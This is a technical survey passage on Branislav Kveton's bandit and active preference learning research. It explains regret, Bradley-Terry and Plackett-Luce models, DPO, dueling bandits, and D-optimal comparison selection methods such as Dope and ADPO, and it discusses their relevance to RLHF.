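# Branislav Kveton's Bandit Research and Its Bearing on RLHF and AI Alignment

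## Kveton's research and how bandits relate to RLHF

Branislav Kveton is a computer scientist at Adobe Research who designs algorithms that learn from partial feedback, such as a click on one of ten links or a person's choice between two answers. Much of this work is on bandits, which are learning problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees feedback only for that action. The name comes from slot machines, because a gambler facing a row of them learns only what the machine just played pays out. Since about 2023, Kveton has also worked on human feedback for language models, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. Researchers in this area use "alignment" fairly narrowly to mean agreement with human-preferred responses, which is a separate matter from whether a model has dangerous goals or would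 deceive the people overseeing it.

### Career and public statements

Kveton was a graduate student at the University of Pittsburgh until 2006, then worked at Intel, Technicolor, Adobe, Google and Amazon, and returned to Adobe as a principal research scientist after leaving Amazon in 2024. The earliest papers in his dblp publication list, updated in March 2026, concern planning under uncertainty. The first with "bandits" in its title dates from 2012.

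Kveton's profile page at Adobe Research, *Branislav Kveton*, describes how the bandit work developed. It began with structured problems, where feedback on one action also gives information about others, for example because the actions are connected in a graph. That led to online learning to rank, in which a system chooses one ordered list from an enormous number of possible lists and sees only a few clicks. Later papers tried to make bandit algorithms more practical, partly by exploring through randomization, which works well with neural networks. The most recent work applies the same ideas to generative models. Kveton argues that the old problems of exploration and statistically efficient adaptation remain, despite the abilities of pre-trained models. Fine-tuning and human judgements are both expensive, so it helps to choose informative examples and reuse judgements already collected.

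In the Adobe Research interview *Our evolving relationship with artificial intelligence* (2025), Kveton calls clicks a very limited form of interaction and conversation with a generative model a much richer one. Most of Kveton's public comments on AI and society also come from this interview. Kveton observes that computers have long beaten people at chess, but that being human also involves empathy, creativity and working in groups, which computers could enhance. For Kveton, the open question is how to find the spot where people advance and "don't feel like technology is a threat". Kveton is hopeful here about tools and their users, but takes no position on catastrophic risk or AI governance.

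### Bandits and regret

Suppose a website will show an article to 1,000 visitors and has two headlines for it. One attracts clicks from 10% of visitors and the other from 6%, but its editors do not know this. Regret is the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start, so each showing of the weaker headline adds 0.04 clicks of regret on average. Alternating between the headlines for all 1,000 visitors loses 20 clicks. Testing each on 100 visitors and then keeping the leader loses 4 clicks if the test picks the right headline and 36 if it picks the wrong one. A longer test is less likely to pick the wrong headline, but it shows the weaker one to more visitors during the test.

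Every bandit algorithm has to balance exploring and exploiting. A good one keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees some information before it acts, such as a visitor's search query, and it learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the context. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prompt as its context and the possible responses as its actions.

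### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model, called the reference policy, that has already learned to imitate example responses. People compare pairs of its responses and choose the one they prefer. A reward model fitted to those choices then scores responses in place of a human judge, and further training teaches the policy to produce responses that score highly.

The step from choices to scores needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

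P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction because only the difference between rewards matters, so comparisons alone can't establish whether both responses were good or both were bad.

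Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about annotators. Each response has one true utility, and disagreement between annotators is noise around it. Each annotator perceives the true utility plus a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between the annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the formula holds exactly.

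The data are also sparse. Sun and colleagues point out that a public arena that ranks chatbots by human votes had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate score for every response, so the reward model computes scores from a numerical representation of the text, and comparisons involving one text also affect the scores of similar texts.

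Sometimes people rank several responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response and then of the best among those remaining. At each step, a response with reward r is chosen with probability proportional to e^r. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the top one comes first with probability e² / (e² + e + 1), or about 67%. The middle one is then chosen over the last with probability 73%, so a person ranks all three in order of reward about 49% of the time. With two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

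Once there is a reward model, policy optimization can begin. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, a paper that Kveton co-authored, give the usual objective. The policy p should maximize the average, over prompts and over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ).

Here p₀ is the reference policy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The penalty matters because the reward model is fit to limited data, and a high score for a response unlike any that people compared may mean very little.

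Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For any given reward, the best policy q under this objective has a closed form:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when p equals q. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

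r(x, y) = β log( q(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless to compute. But Bradley-Terry-Luce uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log( q(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( q(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x) ) ).

Training adjusts q directly until this expression gives high probability to the choices people made. The policy now represents the reward implicitly, and training still relies on the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption.

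The closed form also shows that, under the penalized objective, the size of the reward gaps matters as well as the order of the responses. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7. Sun and colleagues' claim that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order is true when a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but not under this objective.

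### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. Yue and colleagues formalized the problem in 2009. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added context. Web search was a motivating case, because a user's clicks indicate which of two rankings is better more reliably than they indicate how good either one is.

RLHF fits this framework. The prompt is the context, the candidate responses are the options, and an annotator's choice between two responses is the duel. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) studies this setting with Bradley-Terry-Luce feedback and an unknown, non-linear reward function. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the loop for a chatbot. The model generates several responses to a prompt, the system shows two of them, the user picks one, and the system updates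 its preference model before the next prompt. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues list language model alignment as a critical application of contextual dueling bandits, and drop the usual assumption that feedback arrives immediately.

Regret needs a new definition here because the learner shows two options and never sees a reward. Stanford's slides give two versions, both based on how far the best option's chance of beating a shown option exceeds 50%. Strong regret uses the worse of the two options shown, and weak regret uses the better. If the learner shows the best option beside one that would lose to it 70% of the time, strong regret is 0.2 and weak regret is zero. Weak regret seems the natural measure if a user reads both answers and uses the better one, and strong regret if the bad answer can do harm just by being shown.

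In ordinary RLHF, however, neither quantity is the main concern. Developers collect a batch of comparisons from paid annotators and fit a model afterwards. Showing an annotator a poor response costs a little money, but developers care mainly about the quality of the final policy. Kveton's preference papers mostly address this setting. They assume Bradley-Terry-Luce or Plackett-Luce feedback and study how to choose comparisons for a later fit, for instance by D-optimal design, which picks the observations that most shrink uncertainty about the model's parameters. Dueling-bandit algorithms, by contrast, typically try to keep regret low while they learn. The two approaches overlap, though. Dudík and colleagues also analyze a version in which the learner explores freely for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to a policy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*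 (2024) classifies its own method as dueling-bandit work.

Kveton does not seem to have published a dueling-bandit algorithm. No title in dblp's list of his papers or on ML Anthology's *Kveton, Branislav* page mentions the problem. A paper could address it without naming it in the title, but over a career this long the absence is fairly good evidence. He does have a personal link to the topic through Masrour Zoghi, a co-author of *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, who wrote a paper with him two years later on learning to rank from clicks.

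### When no single reward fits

Methods in this field differ in how much they assume about preferences. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), sorts them mainly by these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model makes a strong assumption, that a single number per response captures what people want.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one group of people ranks three responses A, B, C, a second group of equal size ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the population then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can match these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry-Luce fit gives all three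 responses the same reward and predicts a 50-50 split for each pair, although the true split is 67-33. More data will not help because the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the truth. Wang, Sun and Li (2026), in *Preference Is More than Comparisons*, make the same criticism of dueling-bandit methods that rely on parametric reward models.

Much of the dueling-bandit literature aims to find the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head. A cycle in which every option loses to another has no such winner, so it is not obvious what "best" means there. Dudík and colleagues tested how often a Condorcet winner exists by sampling sets of search-ranking functions and simulating users' clicks. The chance that a set had one fell rapidly as the sets grew. Because the experiment simulated search users, it provides little evidence about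 how often preferences over chatbot answers form cycles, but it shows the problem can arise outside contrived examples.

Their replacement is the von Neumann winner, a random mix of options that beats or ties every individual option. In the cycle, the mix picks A, B or C with probability one third each. Against A, it has an even chance when it draws A, a one-third chance of winning when it draws B, and a two-thirds chance when it draws C, which averages to 50%. By symmetry, the same holds against B and C. Such a mix always exists because one can treat the table of win probabilities as a symmetric two-player game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player a strategy that at least breaks even. Adding copies of an option does no harm, whereas under rules that count pairwise victories, a duplicate can change which option wins. That seems useful for language models, which produce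 many near-identical responses.

Dudík and colleagues find the mix by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy chooses one side of the duel and receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This method needs memory proportional to the number of policies, so it can't be used for anything as large as a language model. Their two other methods scale with the logarithm of that number, provided that a separate learning routine can solve classification problems over the policies.

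Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, bring the game-theoretic goal to RLHF. They replace the reward difference with μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are feature vectors for the two responses, μ is a function such as the sigmoid, and Θ is a matrix whose transpose is its own negative, so that swapping the responses swaps the odds. Two features are enough to represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. For example, if A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on the unit circle and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the score of one response against another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. With a sigmoid μ, each response then beats the next about 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that the regret of a simple greedy algorithm over T rounds grows only with the square of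 log T. The proof requires sufficiently diverse features and a routine that can compute the equilibrium of the estimated game. The second requirement is demanding for a real language model.

None of this protects a minority. If 60% of people prefer A to B with a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer B to A just as strongly, together they choose A about 58% of the time. A Bradley-Terry-Luce model fitted to those choices estimates a gap of 0.31, the same as it would for a population in which everyone was nearly indifferent. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the optimized model then answers A about 96% of the time, so the 40% almost never get the response they strongly want. With only two options, the von Neumann winner is the majority's choice, so it selects A every time.

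### Several objectives at once

The paper by Mukherjee and colleagues offers a partial answer, since it does not force all preferences into one score. In their example, a user asks for help lowering their taxes. Suggesting tax evasion is helpful but harmful, while suggesting a move to a low-tax country is harmless but useless to most people. Earlier methods generally require weights on such objectives, either during training or when the model is in use. The paper's algorithm, HaM, trains several policies together without weights so that they cover different trade-offs, and users then choose among them.

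HaM first scores each policy between 0 and 1 on each objective. The score is the log-probability the policy assigns to the responses in a dataset, weighted by their rewards on that objective and rescaled. With two objectives, a policy's scores mark the corner of a rectangle that starts at the origin, and HaM maximizes the area that the rectangles cover together. Two policies at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) cover 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.39, while two policies at (0.8, 0.3) cover only 0.24, so maximizing the area favors policies that are good and different from one another. With more objectives, the area becomes a hypervolume. The computation needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of policies, but the experiments mostly used five, built as separate output layers on one shared network to save memory.

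Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with a method that trains on fixed weighted sums and with Rewards in Context, which writes the desired scores into the prompt. HaM beat both methods on harmlessness against humor in all three model settings. On harmlessness against helpfulness, it beat both with a 350-million-parameter model, only the weighted sums with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and neither when the smaller model had extra rounds of training on newly generated responses. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and reward models did all the scoring, so the experiments do not establish that people would see the same improvements.

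HaM also separates objectives rather than people, so each objective has a single reward function. If that function came from pooled comparisons, it still hides disagreement about what counts as harmless or helpful. HaM also offers some trade-offs that nobody should deploy. In the sample responses in the paper's appendix, one policy answers a question about suicide by listing drugs, while another says it cannot give medical advice.

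## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Some human judgements are far more useful for RLHF than others. If a reward model already predicts an annotator's choice with well-founded 99% confidence, paying for that choice adds almost no information. Active preference learning is the study of which comparisons to ask people for. Kveton's papers on it mostly use D-optimal design, which statisticians developed for planning experiments.

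### D-optimal design and Dope

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024), which Kveton co-authored, starts from a pool of questions with several candidate answers each. The paper describes each question-answer pair with a feature vector x of d numbers and models its reward as xᵀθ, a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights θ are unknown but the same for every question, so feedback on one question also improves predictions about others. The goal is to rank the answers to every question correctly, including questions that no annotator saw.

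Their algorithm, Dope (for "D-optimal preference elicitation"), has four steps:

1. Represent each question i by a matrix Aᵢ. If annotators rate answers one by one, its columns are the answers' feature vectors. If annotators rank the answers, its columns are the differences between those vectors, because only reward differences affect a ranking.
2. Find the sampling probabilities π(i) that maximize log det V, where V = Σ π(i) Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ.
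3. Draw questions with these probabilities, repeats allowed, and collect feedback on them.
4. Estimate θ, by least squares for ratings or by fitting a Plackett-Luce model for rankings, and sort the answers to every question by estimated reward.

The information matrix V is large in the directions of feature space that the sampled questions cover well, and its inverse measures the remaining uncertainty. Maximizing the determinant of V shrinks the volume of the region where θ plausibly lies.

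The design with the largest log det V, which gives the region the smallest volume, also minimizes the worst-case uncertainty over questions, where the uncertainty for question i is the trace of Aᵢᵀ V⁻¹ Aᵢ. This matters because a region with a small volume could still be long in one direction, which would make predictions poor for some questions. The original Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem covers observations with a single feature vector each, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend it to matrices. At the optimum, the worst-case uncertainty equals d. Some optimal design needs at most d(d+1)/2 different questions, however many the pool contains.

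In an example from the paper, with numbers filled in, there are 1,000 questions with two answers each, and annotators rate both answers. The first answer has features (1, 0, 0) in 999 of the questions and (0, 1, 0) in the last one. The second answer always has features (0, 0, 1). If p is the probability of asking the last question, V is diagonal with entries 1 − p, p and 1. Its determinant, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 1/2, so the optimal design sends about 100 of 200 queries to the last question. Uniform sampling sends it 0.2 queries on average, and there is an 82% chance that it is never asked. The uncertainty is 1/p + 1 for the last question and 1/(1 − p) + 1 for each of the others. Both equal 3, the number of features, under the optimal design, but they are 1,001 and about 2 under uniform sampling.

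Using half of the 200 queries on one question in a thousand makes sense only if the worst case is what matters. A design that minimized average uncertainty over the 1,000 questions would use about 6 queries on the unusual one. Mukherjee and colleagues mention an average objective but leave it for future work. The worst-case objective seems right if the unusual question is about self-harm, and wasteful if it is a garbled prompt that no user will send again. The features alone may not distinguish these cases.

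For ratings, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest squared prediction error shrinks at a rate of d²/n after n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, the same argument gives a weaker bound of dL/n for uniform sampling, where L is the number of questions. The bound for rankings has an extra factor of K⁶ for K answers, which may be an artefact of the proof. Mukherjee and colleagues do not prove that any of these rates is the best possible.

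Dope's probabilities do not depend on the feedback, so a team can compute them in advance and send out all the questions at once. For rankings, this requires an approximation, because the information in a comparison also depends on how close the two rewards are, which nobody knows beforehand. Dope replaces that part with a constant lower bound. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit with two answers per question.

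They tested Dope on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, with five answers each. Dope needed 150 queries to match the ranking accuracy that the best baseline reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each, it needed 300 queries to match what the closest baselines, including uniform random sampling, reached with 1,000.

These savings of about 70% were measured under favorable conditions. Mukherjee and colleagues compressed each text embedding from 768 numbers to 10 for Nectar and 6 for Anthropic's data, then multiplied the question and answer embeddings to get 100 and 36 features. They fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the real data and used it to simulate all the feedback. The simulated annotators therefore followed exactly the model that Dope assumes, with the same features.

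### Making large designs affordable

Dope takes the set of answers to each question as given. If there are N answers and a person can rank only K at a time, someone also has to choose which K to show from N-choose-K possible sets. With 100 answers and K = 10, there are about 17 trillion sets, too many to list.

*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani et al., 2024), which Kveton also co-authored, addresses this with an algorithm called DopeWolfe. It builds on the Frank-Wolfe method, which constructs a design gradually. At each step, Frank-Wolfe finds the subset whose extra probability would raise log det V fastest and shifts some probability to it. Finding that subset normally requires checking all of them. DopeWolfe instead checks a random sample, up to 100,000 subsets in the largest experiments, and takes the best one.

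Two shortcuts reduce the computation in each step. The score of a subset is a sum over the pairs of answers in it, so the algorithm scores each pair once and then adds up the scores for each subset. With 100 answers, there are only 4,950 pairs. Each step also changes V in only a few directions, so the algorithm can update the inverse of V quickly instead of recalculating it in full.

The convergence guarantee is weak, though. The bound on the number of steps grows with the ratio of all subsets to sampled ones, which is about 170 million in the example above. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best subset. Thekumparampil and colleagues did not see this slowdown in practice. With 161,700 possible subsets, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a large server, and about 100 steps were typically enough.

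On three question-answering datasets with simulated feedback, DopeWolfe gave more accurate rankings than uniform sampling and two clustering methods. It also beat uniform sampling on two search datasets with real rankings of 100 answers. Accuracy improved as K, the number of answers ranked at once, grew. This may not hold for human annotators, because the rankings were already in the datasets and a person asked to order ten long answers may do it carelessly.

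### Active learning for DPO

Dope and DopeWolfe learn a reward model. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply D-optimal design to the policy itself. A language model has far too many parameters for an information matrix over all of them, so they treat everything below the last layer as fixed. The policy is then log-linear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to exp(φ(x, y)ᵀθ), where φ(x, y) is the last layer's representation of prompt and response. For a pair of responses i, the DPO formula for the probability that the first one wins becomes

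μᵢ = σ( β(φᵢᵀθ − bᵢ) ),

where φᵢ is the difference between the two representations and bᵢ is the log-odds of the first response over the second under the reference policy. This is almost ordinary logistic regression. Its information matrix is the sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the chosen pairs, with

vᵢ = β √( μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) ) φᵢ.

The method uses the weight μ(1 − μ), which Dope leaves out. This weight is 0.25 for a predicted 50-50 split, 0.09 for 90-10 and 0.01 for 99-1, so the method favors pairs whose outcome is uncertain, provided they also differ from pairs already chosen.

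The algorithm, ADPO, keeps a running information matrix H and greedily chooses the pair with the largest vᵀH⁻¹v, which is also the pair that most increases log det H. If H is the identity matrix and v has length 1, choosing that pair increases log det H by log 2, or 0.69. Choosing an identical pair next adds only 0.41, while a pair with a perpendicular v of length 1 still adds 0.69. After each choice, the algorithm gets a human label, adds vvᵀ to H and re-estimates θ, which changes all the weights. To save time in the experiments, Kveton and colleagues re-estimated θ only when the number of labels reached 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and considered only 256 random candidates per round.

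A variant, ADPO+, starts with labels for the whole dataset, uses all of them to estimate θ once, and then selects a subset for training the language model. This saves computation but not annotation. Stanford's course slides, which recommend ADPO for language model alignment, describe ADPO+ as selecting from unlabelled pairs, but the published algorithm takes the labels as input. Ji and colleagues had already used the name ADPO in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* for a different method, which selects by estimated reward differences.

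Kveton and colleagues prove that, for both of their algorithms, the largest error in the predicted log-odds over the dataset is of order d/√n, ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of labels n halves the bound. The proof assumes log-linear policies, bounded features and parameters, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It also assumes that the dataset is diverse enough for the best remaining pair to always be nearly as informative as any pair already used, but they don't bound the difference. The error is measured against the policy that DPO would learn from the full dataset, so if that policy is bad, ADPO will approximate a bad policy with fewer labels.

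The first experiments used preference data built from the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a logistic model simulated the choices. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the maximum error that random selection reached with 32,768. ADPO came second on this measure and was never worse than random selection or the other baselines.

Results with language models were weaker. Kveton and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on samples from 5,000 Nectar prompts with two responses each. ADPO+ clearly produced the largest margins in favor of preferred responses and the highest likelihood of human choices. ADPO, the version that saves labels, was only among the best three of five methods at larger sample sizes. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, showed no clear trend. Kveton and colleagues think this is because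 many of the paired responses are about equally good. The methods also had little room to choose different data, because the samples included roughly 2,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 prompts. All of these measures use existing responses, so the experiment does not show whether the trained models write better ones.

Kveton also co-authored FisherSFT (2025), which uses the same log-determinant criterion to choose example texts for supervised fine-tuning, where there are no comparisons.

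### Newer methods and random selection

ADPO chooses from a fixed pool of responses using fixed features, and both go out of date as training changes the model. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, tries to fix this in two ways. It replaces the last-layer features with gradients, which describe how each response's implicit reward would change if the model's trainable weights changed, and it has the model write new responses in every round. The theory is based on neural dueling bandits, so it does not need a linear reward. However, the proof covers simple fully connected networks, and the extension to language models is an informal argument.

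ActiveDPO generally produced the highest-reward responses for a given number of labels in tests on summarization and question answering with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. A public reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the tests do not show that people would prefer those responses. Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of one model on different examples and gave both the same three sets of preference data. The best set for one version was the worst for the other, which is a problem for any plan to buy one optimal dataset and reuse it for every later model.

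Random selection is harder to beat than the theory might suggest. In tests by Lin and colleagues, an earlier active method did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They expect selection methods to perform alike on very noisy data, and say the differences also tend to shrink for larger models.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for selecting which responses to judge. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection method picked two, and another language model judged them. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The team treats differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

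| Method | Pair selected | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best response under each of two plausible reward functions | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS (new) | The best response under one plausible reward function and the worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
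| DeltaUCB (new) | The pair with the largest plausible quality gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With DPO, random selection beat all three established dueling-bandit methods. With reward models, it beat two of them, and its difference from InfoMax was within noise. The dueling-bandit methods designed to find good responses tend to pair two strong ones, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that DPO learns more from a clear contrast. Their two new methods seek pairs with such a contrast, and with 5,000 to 10,000 labels they outperformed random selection with 60,000.

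This is not a direct test of Kveton's methods. Melikidze and colleagues did not include D-optimal design, and they chose two responses for every prompt, whereas ADPO chooses which prompts to label. InfoMax is the closest method they tested, since it also selects for uncertainty regardless of quality. Its poor result with DPO suggests that the most informative comparison for estimating rewards may not be the best one for training a policy.

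Kveton's papers note that uniform sampling is competitive when the data cover the feature space evenly. In the earlier example, uniform sampling would have been the optimal design if 500 of the 1,000 questions had revealed each feature. D-optimal selection should help most with a lopsided pool, such as logs from a chatbot whose users mostly ask the same few things.

### Near-ties

Researchers disagree about whether to ask people to compare responses that are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these pairs deserve more attention than D-optimal design gives them. If the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2, it is clear which response is better, and another label is unnecessary. If the gap is 0.1 ± 0.5, either response could be better, even though the uncertainty is smaller. Their greedy algorithm therefore picks the pair whose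 uncertainty most exceeds its estimated gap.

Zhao and Jun compare this rule with one that looks only at uncertainty, in a problem with d independent directions where the gap is 1 in all but one direction and a small ε in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their rule needs d + 1/ε² labels and the other needs d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, those are 200 and 10,000 labels. On Anthropic's preference data, their rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects, but their formula for this baseline includes an estimate based on those labels, so the cause is unclear. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight new responses, their rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence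 intervals included zero.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They measure how much the predicted preference probability varies across pairs of responses to the same prompt. If every pair is close to 50-50, this variance is near zero, and they prove that such a prompt can produce only a small DPO update. The bound is proportional to the cube root of the variance. It does not imply that high-variance prompts are useful, but the experiments support that claim. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's original annotations, gave better results than training on all of them.

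Much of the conflict comes from different goals. Zhao and Jun want the correct sign for every pair, so a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as any other. Such a mistake matters little for a policy, because the two responses are almost equally good. Near-ties also take many more answers to settle. If 52% of people prefer one response, a 95% confidence interval typically needs about 2,400 independent answers to exclude an even split, compared with about 100 if 60% prefer it.

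Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a near-tie is still informative about θ, because the choice probability changes fastest when the reward gap is close to zero. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.5 moves the probability from 50% to 62%, while raising it from 4 to 4.5 moves it from 98.2% to 98.9%. But this depends on people's choices following the formula even when they have little reason to prefer either answer. If annotators break ties by picking the longer answer or the first one shown, a method that concentrates on near-ties will collect a lot of data about those habits.

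### When the preference model is wrong

Choosing comparisons well speeds up estimation of the assumed preference model, but it doesn't correct a wrong model and can make its errors worse. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, comparing every pair equally often gave all three the same reward. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, and the first of each pair wins two thirds of the time, the fit puts a reward gap of 0.69 between neighbors and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. The choice of comparisons affects how quickly the estimate converges and, if the model is misspecified, also what it converges to.

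Optimal designs can also make the problem harder to detect, because they may leave out much of the pool. With the 36 features in the Anthropic experiment, some optimal design needs at most 666 of the 2,000 questions. This is efficient if rewards are linear in the features, but if they aren't, there may be no data on the other questions to show it. It would be sensible to use part of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons and check the model's predictions against them.

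## Exploring when the reward model is uncertain

Methods such as ADPO choose comparisons from existing responses. When a system also generates new responses as it learns, its current reward estimates affect which responses people see, and therefore which mistakes they can correct.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

The two headlines from earlier attract clicks from 10% and 6% of visitors. A greedy learner shows each one once and then always shows whichever has the higher average. The better headline has a 90% chance of getting no click on its first showing, which leaves its average at zero. The other headline's average can never fall below zero, so if ties go to that headline, the better one never appears again.

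Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, turn this argument into a lower bound on regret. If a coin flip made in advance decides ties, the learner loses on average at least 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.04 × 999 ≈ 18 clicks over 1,000 visitors, nearly as many as it would lose by alternating between the headlines. Showing each headline ten times first reduces the bound to about 7, but the bound still grows almost in proportion to the number of visitors. Kveton and colleagues state the result for a learner that randomly resamples its past rewards before averaging them, which doesn't help here because any resample of a history of zeros is also all zeros.

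The same thing can happen in RLHF. If a reward model underrates concise answers, training makes the policy produce fewer of them, and annotators rarely get the chance to correct the scores. Random sampling from the language model provides some variety, but it doesn't target responses whose rewards are uncertain.

### Randomizing the estimates

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data so far. In each round it draws one set of parameters and takes the action that would be best if they were true. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. The distribution is easy to compute for click rates but takes a lot of computation for neural networks.

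Kveton's alternatives randomize the data instead. The algorithm in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, called Giro, adds made-up zeros and ones to an option's history for every real reward, then resamples the history and averages the result. With one zero and one one added per real reward, a headline that was shown once and failed has the history 0, 0, 1. A resample of three contains at least one 1 about 70% of the time, so the headline can win again.

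Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, drop the resampling. For an option with s tries and total reward V, the algorithm flips a × s fair coins, counts the heads U, and estimates the option's value as

(V + U) / ((a + 1)s).

The algorithm flips new coins in every round and picks the option with the highest estimate. The coins pull all estimates towards one half, but on average they preserve the order of the options. They add a variance of a / (4(a + 1)²s) to each estimate, where a is the number of coins per try and s is the number of times the option has been tried, so the added variance shrinks as tries accumulate.

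Suppose a = 3, option A has earned a reward on 60 of 100 tries, and option B on 2 of 4. The estimates average 0.525 for A and 0.5 for B, with standard deviations of about 0.02 and 0.11. B's estimate is higher about 40% of the time, so the learner keeps trying it. If B had earned 50 rewards in 100 tries, its estimate would be higher about 20% of the time. With 1,000 tries each and success rates of 60% and 50%, this would happen about 0.5% of the time.

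Kveton and colleagues prove that when a is greater than 2, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In simulations with ten options, a = 1.1 was competitive with Thompson sampling, although only an informal argument covers that setting. With a = 0.5 there was too little noise, and regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

### From rewards to comparisons

*Randomized Exploration in Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Zaheer and colleagues, 2019) extends these ideas to options described by features. An option with feature vector x has expected reward μ(xᵀθ), where μ is a known increasing function and θ is unknown. If μ is the sigmoid, the reward model is logistic regression.

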